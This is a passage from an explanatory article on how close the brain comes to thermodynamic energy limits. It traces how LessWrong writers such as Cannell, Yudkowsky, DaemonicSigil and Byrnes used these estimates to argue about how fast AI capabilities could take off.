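A ratio of total energy use is weak evidence for that. Whether compression is worthwhile depends on how much energy the brain would save by sending one bit less, and an animal might use 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation because the communication is useful enough to justify it. Xie and Alanwar also cite a more useful rule, that an axon's volume and energy use rise with the square of its transmission rate, which is a reason to send less information and to send it slowly. Neither the ratio nor the rule establishes what form an AI system's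 internal representations should take. Xie and Alanwar rely on other evidence for that, including people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language and can still do algebra.

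## Brain energy in the dispute over AI, 2022–2026

On the forum LessWrong, the brain's energy use became evidence in an argument about how fast AI could improve. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell concluded that the brain uses close to the practical minimum of energy. If so, he reasoned, most of the possible improvement in computer hardware would already have been made by the time it matched the brain, and the takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to something far more capable, would be slower. If the brain instead used a million times the minimum, hardware could still improve a million-fold after AI reached human level. That might take two decades at the usual rate, but AI systems that helped to improve hardware could shorten it greatly, and the takeoff would be fast.

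### The least energy a brain could use

Cannell assumed more energy per bit than the Landauer limit, because a bit at the limit is hard to distinguish from thermal noise. *Brain Efficiency* gives an error rate of 49% for a switch that uses 0.02 electronvolts, roughly the limit, and 1% for one that uses 0.1 electronvolts. For highly reliable signals, he allowed one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules).

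Cannell treated each synaptic event as a multiplication of the incoming signal by the strength of the synapse, the operation that artificial neural networks perform with numbers. A synapse does this by letting ions through a membrane. Each ion's passage is partly random, so a precise result takes many ions, and distinguishing twice as many levels takes four times as many ions. For 8 bits, or 256 levels, this rule gives about 65,000 ions, which Cannell rounded up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per ion, each event needs at least about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such operations per second, and therefore needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for synaptic computation.

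Cannell applied the rule to ions within a synapse. Levy applied the same rule to synaptic events within a neuron to get ½ log₂ N bits for the neuron.

Cannell modelled an axon or a metal wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, with 0.1 to 1 electronvolt lost each time a bit moves to the next tile. The brain has roughly a billion metres of axons and dendrites. At ten bits per second, they would need about 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. Wiring and synapses together would need 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell put the whole brain's power use at 10 watts, 5 to 50 times as much, and concluded that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit for its size.

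The minimum energy depends on the choice of 8 bits. Measurements that Cannell cited put synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at about 5 bits on average, and a 5-bit multiplication needs only a 64th as many ions as an 8-bit one. Cannell answered that the most precise synapses dominate the total, because each extra bit quadruples the energy. That is true, but the total depends on how many synapses reach 8 bits. If one in ten did, the minimum at 10¹⁴ events per second would be about 0.01 watts.

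### What 0.1 watts implies for each side

*Brain Efficiency* does not mention Levy and Calvert, but Cannell did cite a 2017 paper by Chandan Singh and Levy on interpulse intervals, one of several sources for the rate of ten bits per second. He cited Lennie and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle for the energy that the brain's wiring actually uses, and Attwell and Laughlin for the number of ions that cross a synapse. The best-known reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil, does not mention Levy and Calvert either. Both sides of the dispute could still use Levy and Calvert's figure.

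Dividing Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts among 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second gives 10⁻¹⁵ joules per event. That is almost exactly Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication, so by this count the cortex wastes very little energy. It is also about 340,000 times the Landauer limit. Since a neuron needs about 2,000 events to produce about six bits, the energy per bit is about 10⁸ times the limit, as Levy and Calvert reported.

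Engineers rate AI chips by the multiplications they perform, even though a single output may combine thousands of products. Counting synaptic events is therefore a fair way to compare a brain with a chip, if each event is equivalent to one multiplication. But a fast takeoff could also come from a design that produces the same output in fewer steps, and a comparison that counts every step as useful work cannot rule that out.

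The audit also makes the upper end of Cannell's range hard to accept. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, 8-bit synapses would need at least 1 watt, ten times the 0.1 watts Levy and Calvert estimate for computation. Either the brain performs fewer or less precise operations, or their estimate is too low. Cannell took the similarity between his minimums for wiring and for synapses as some evidence for the higher number of operations. Levy and Calvert's 35-to-1 ratio of communication to computation weakens that inference, though their 3.5 watts for communication is 3.5 to 35 times his minimum for wiring, which fits his view of wiring fairly well.

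### Thousands of ions for one signal

In April 2023 Cannell used his estimate to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who expects that AI could suddenly become far more capable than people and kill everyone. Yudkowsky had said the brain was about a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows, or more exactly half a million times. He pointed to the thousands of ions that a neuron pumps in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite.

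Yudkowsky replied that Cannell's conclusion failed a basic sanity check. A synapse sends about 10,000 transmitter molecules to pass on one signal and then has to recover them, while thousands of ions cross the receiving membrane and have to be returned. Each step uses energy that the cell cannot get back. He did not see how such a process could come within a factor of a thousand of the limit.

Cannell answered that, besides passing on a bit, a synapse stores a connection strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it during learning. He said a digital circuit would need tens of thousands of tiny switches to do the same work. Yudkowsky replied that this still did not explain why the work needed so many molecules.

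The two men disagreed more about what the brain's energy achieves than about how much it uses. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is close to the 340,000 that Levy and Calvert's estimate gives for each synaptic event. Nearly all of that energy is wasted if the event transmits one bit, but very little is wasted if it performs an 8-bit analog multiplication.

Cannell's answer to the question about redundancy was that an analog device gets its precision from large numbers of particles. But a single synaptic event is unlikely to be that precise. In Attwell and Laughlin's budget, three out of four spikes that reach a terminal release no transmitter. A synapse may hold a precise average strength over many spikes, but the result of any one spike depends mostly on chance.

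### Erasing bits and moving them

DaemonicSigil argued that Cannell had mistaken engineering difficulties for laws of physics. A reliable bit may need an electronvolt to hold it steady, but a machine could in principle recover all but about 0.02 electronvolts of that when it erases the bit. Physics also does not require multiplication to be analog. By DaemonicSigil's estimate, the minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analog version.

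Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which throw away all of a bit's energy when they erase it, as brains and all current chips do. He rejected the figure of 0.32 electronvolts because it left out the design of a working multiplier and its wiring. In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's post, he accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". This was a large concession, since his original wording suggested that physics itself rules out a much better machine. His remaining claim was a forecast that nobody would soon build computers that recover their energy.

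DaemonicSigil later worked through a method of erasure that was reliable and close to the Landauer limit. Michael Frank, a specialist in energy-recovering computers whose work both sides had cited, commented that such methods can do better than discarding the whole bit, but usually take longer. He added that most analyses leave out the energy needed to control the process, and recommended studying a specific mechanism in detail.

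Cannell's argument about wires fared worse. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that sending a bit along a wire does not require a minimum energy that grows with distance. In a short wire on a chip, the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same time, so the wire does not act as a chain of tiles that each copy the bit to the next. Chips lose energy mainly by charging or discharging the wire whenever its voltage changes. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise on the wire. The loss rises with the square of the voltage, so chips use roughly a million times more energy on wires than the signal requires.

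Byrnes thought a million-fold saving would be very hard but not impossible. It would take billions of tiny voltage converters, or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. He accepted that Cannell's formula came close to the losses in real chips, but thought this was mostly coincidence.

A user called spxtr gave an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable as a counterexample. A 1-watt signal sent through the cable arrives at 94 milliwatts, and the cable can carry at most about 160 billion bits per second by Shannon's formula. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, well below the 10 that Cannell had given as a lower bound. The example shows that the bound is not a general law, although the cable is far too thick to show how to build a better chip or brain.

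Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had invited such criticism with *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). He was initially sympathetic to Cannell and thought that DaemonicSigil's first post relied too much on exotic computers. Three months later, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he gave $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested testing the bound on a cable. By then he was "much more skeptical" of Cannell's position and thought the tile model "likely invalid", though he still found many of Cannell's points about computer design sensible. He described himself as a layman and judged whether arguments were new and substantial, so the prizes do not settle how efficient the brain is. The winning arguments were mostly about erasure and wires, and did not establish how much useful work a synapse does.

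One of Cannell's arguments about wiring still holds because it depends only on the measured losses of real wires. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, keeps most of its data in separate memory about 3 centimetres away. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that fetching every connection strength in a brain-sized network once would use almost 3,000 joules, and that doing so a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores its connection strengths in the synapses that use them and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times less data.

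### Why watts do not give operations per second

In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's abilities. He thought 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would more likely than not be enough with the right software, though his plausible range spanned many powers of ten. Cannell reached a similar central figure but thought the range much too wide, arguing that the energy needed for wiring and precise analog operations ruled out the higher values.

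Carlsmith used energy only to set an upper limit. A brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, but it may erase fewer. The physicist David Wolpert, interviewed for the report in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), expected estimates based on the Landauer limit to be far too high, because a neuron uses such complicated machinery to send one bit along an axon. He noted that some other processes in cells, such as making proteins, are very efficient.

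The number of operations per second that 0.1 watts would support depends on how much energy each operation uses. The table shows this number under different assumptions.

| Operation | Energy per operation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 5-bit multiplication at Cannell's minimum | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8-bit multiplication at Cannell's minimum | 10⁻¹⁵ J | 10¹⁴ |
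| One interpulse interval from 2,000 synaptic events | 2 × 10⁻¹² J | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

The answers differ by a factor of almost a billion. Anyone who picks a row by assuming that the brain is efficient cannot use the result as evidence of its efficiency.

A commenter in the prize discussion raised a related problem. Simulating a container of gas might take 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that doesn't mean the gas performs them. A chip's rating counts multiplications it can perform on any numbers a programmer supplies, whereas a count of synaptic operations describes the work needed to imitate the brain's parts. Cannell replied that synapses do useful work of the same kind as an artificial network's multiplications, and that how well a brain uses them depends on its software. That is reasonable, but it means that his hardware estimate cannot show how much computation intelligence requires.

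*Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares brains and computers by communication instead. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. One reason AI Impacts gives for the comparison is that the brain uses a substantial part of its energy to send spikes along axons. Levy and Calvert's ratio strengthens the case for such a measure, but it does not give the brain's TEPS, which depends on how often neurons fire and how many connections they have.

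### Cheap electricity and better software

Some readers of *Brain Efficiency* thought the brain's efficiency mattered little for AI. One compared the brain to a bird, which may fly further per calorie than a jet but cannot compete because fuel is cheap and speed is valuable. The brain evolved when food was scarce, but a company can buy as much electricity as it can afford.

Cannell agreed in part. He estimated that about 1,000 GPUs could hold a brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at once, using a kilowatt per copy. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 per copy per year, far less than a worker's pay. He conceded that energy would probably not determine whether the first human-level AI was affordable, but he expected it to limit how many copies could run and how fast, because the world cannot expand its power supply quickly.

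Byrnes doubted that a fast takeoff would depend on better chips, since designing and making them takes too long. He thought it more likely to come from better code, more training or more of the same chips. This is a stronger objection to Cannell's argument than the one about wires, because it would hold even if the brain were perfectly efficient.

Cannell replied that the brain's software is efficient too. In April 2023, commenting on DaemonicSigil's post, he forecast limited room for gains in software efficiency, slow growth in GPU supply, and mostly smooth progress towards a singularity in about 2048, when AI would transform the world beyond recognition. He called the argument for software efficiency "softer and less quantitative" than the one for hardware.

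Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the algorithmic efficiency of AI software improved about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would have improved about 500-fold in the three and a half years after Cannell's forecast.

Cannell could reply that AI software started far behind the brain's and is still catching up. He had estimated in *Brain Efficiency* that a larger version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person does to reach human performance. By that estimate, software could improve a great deal before AI learns as efficiently as a person. But this reply would not support the argument for a slow takeoff, because improvements of that size do not require better hardware.

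Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (2026) that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. Despite this gap, AI has advanced quickly, much as the critics who pointed to cheap electricity expected. Cannell's concern about the supply of chips and power does not depend on his brain estimate, and a shortage of either could still slow a takeoff.
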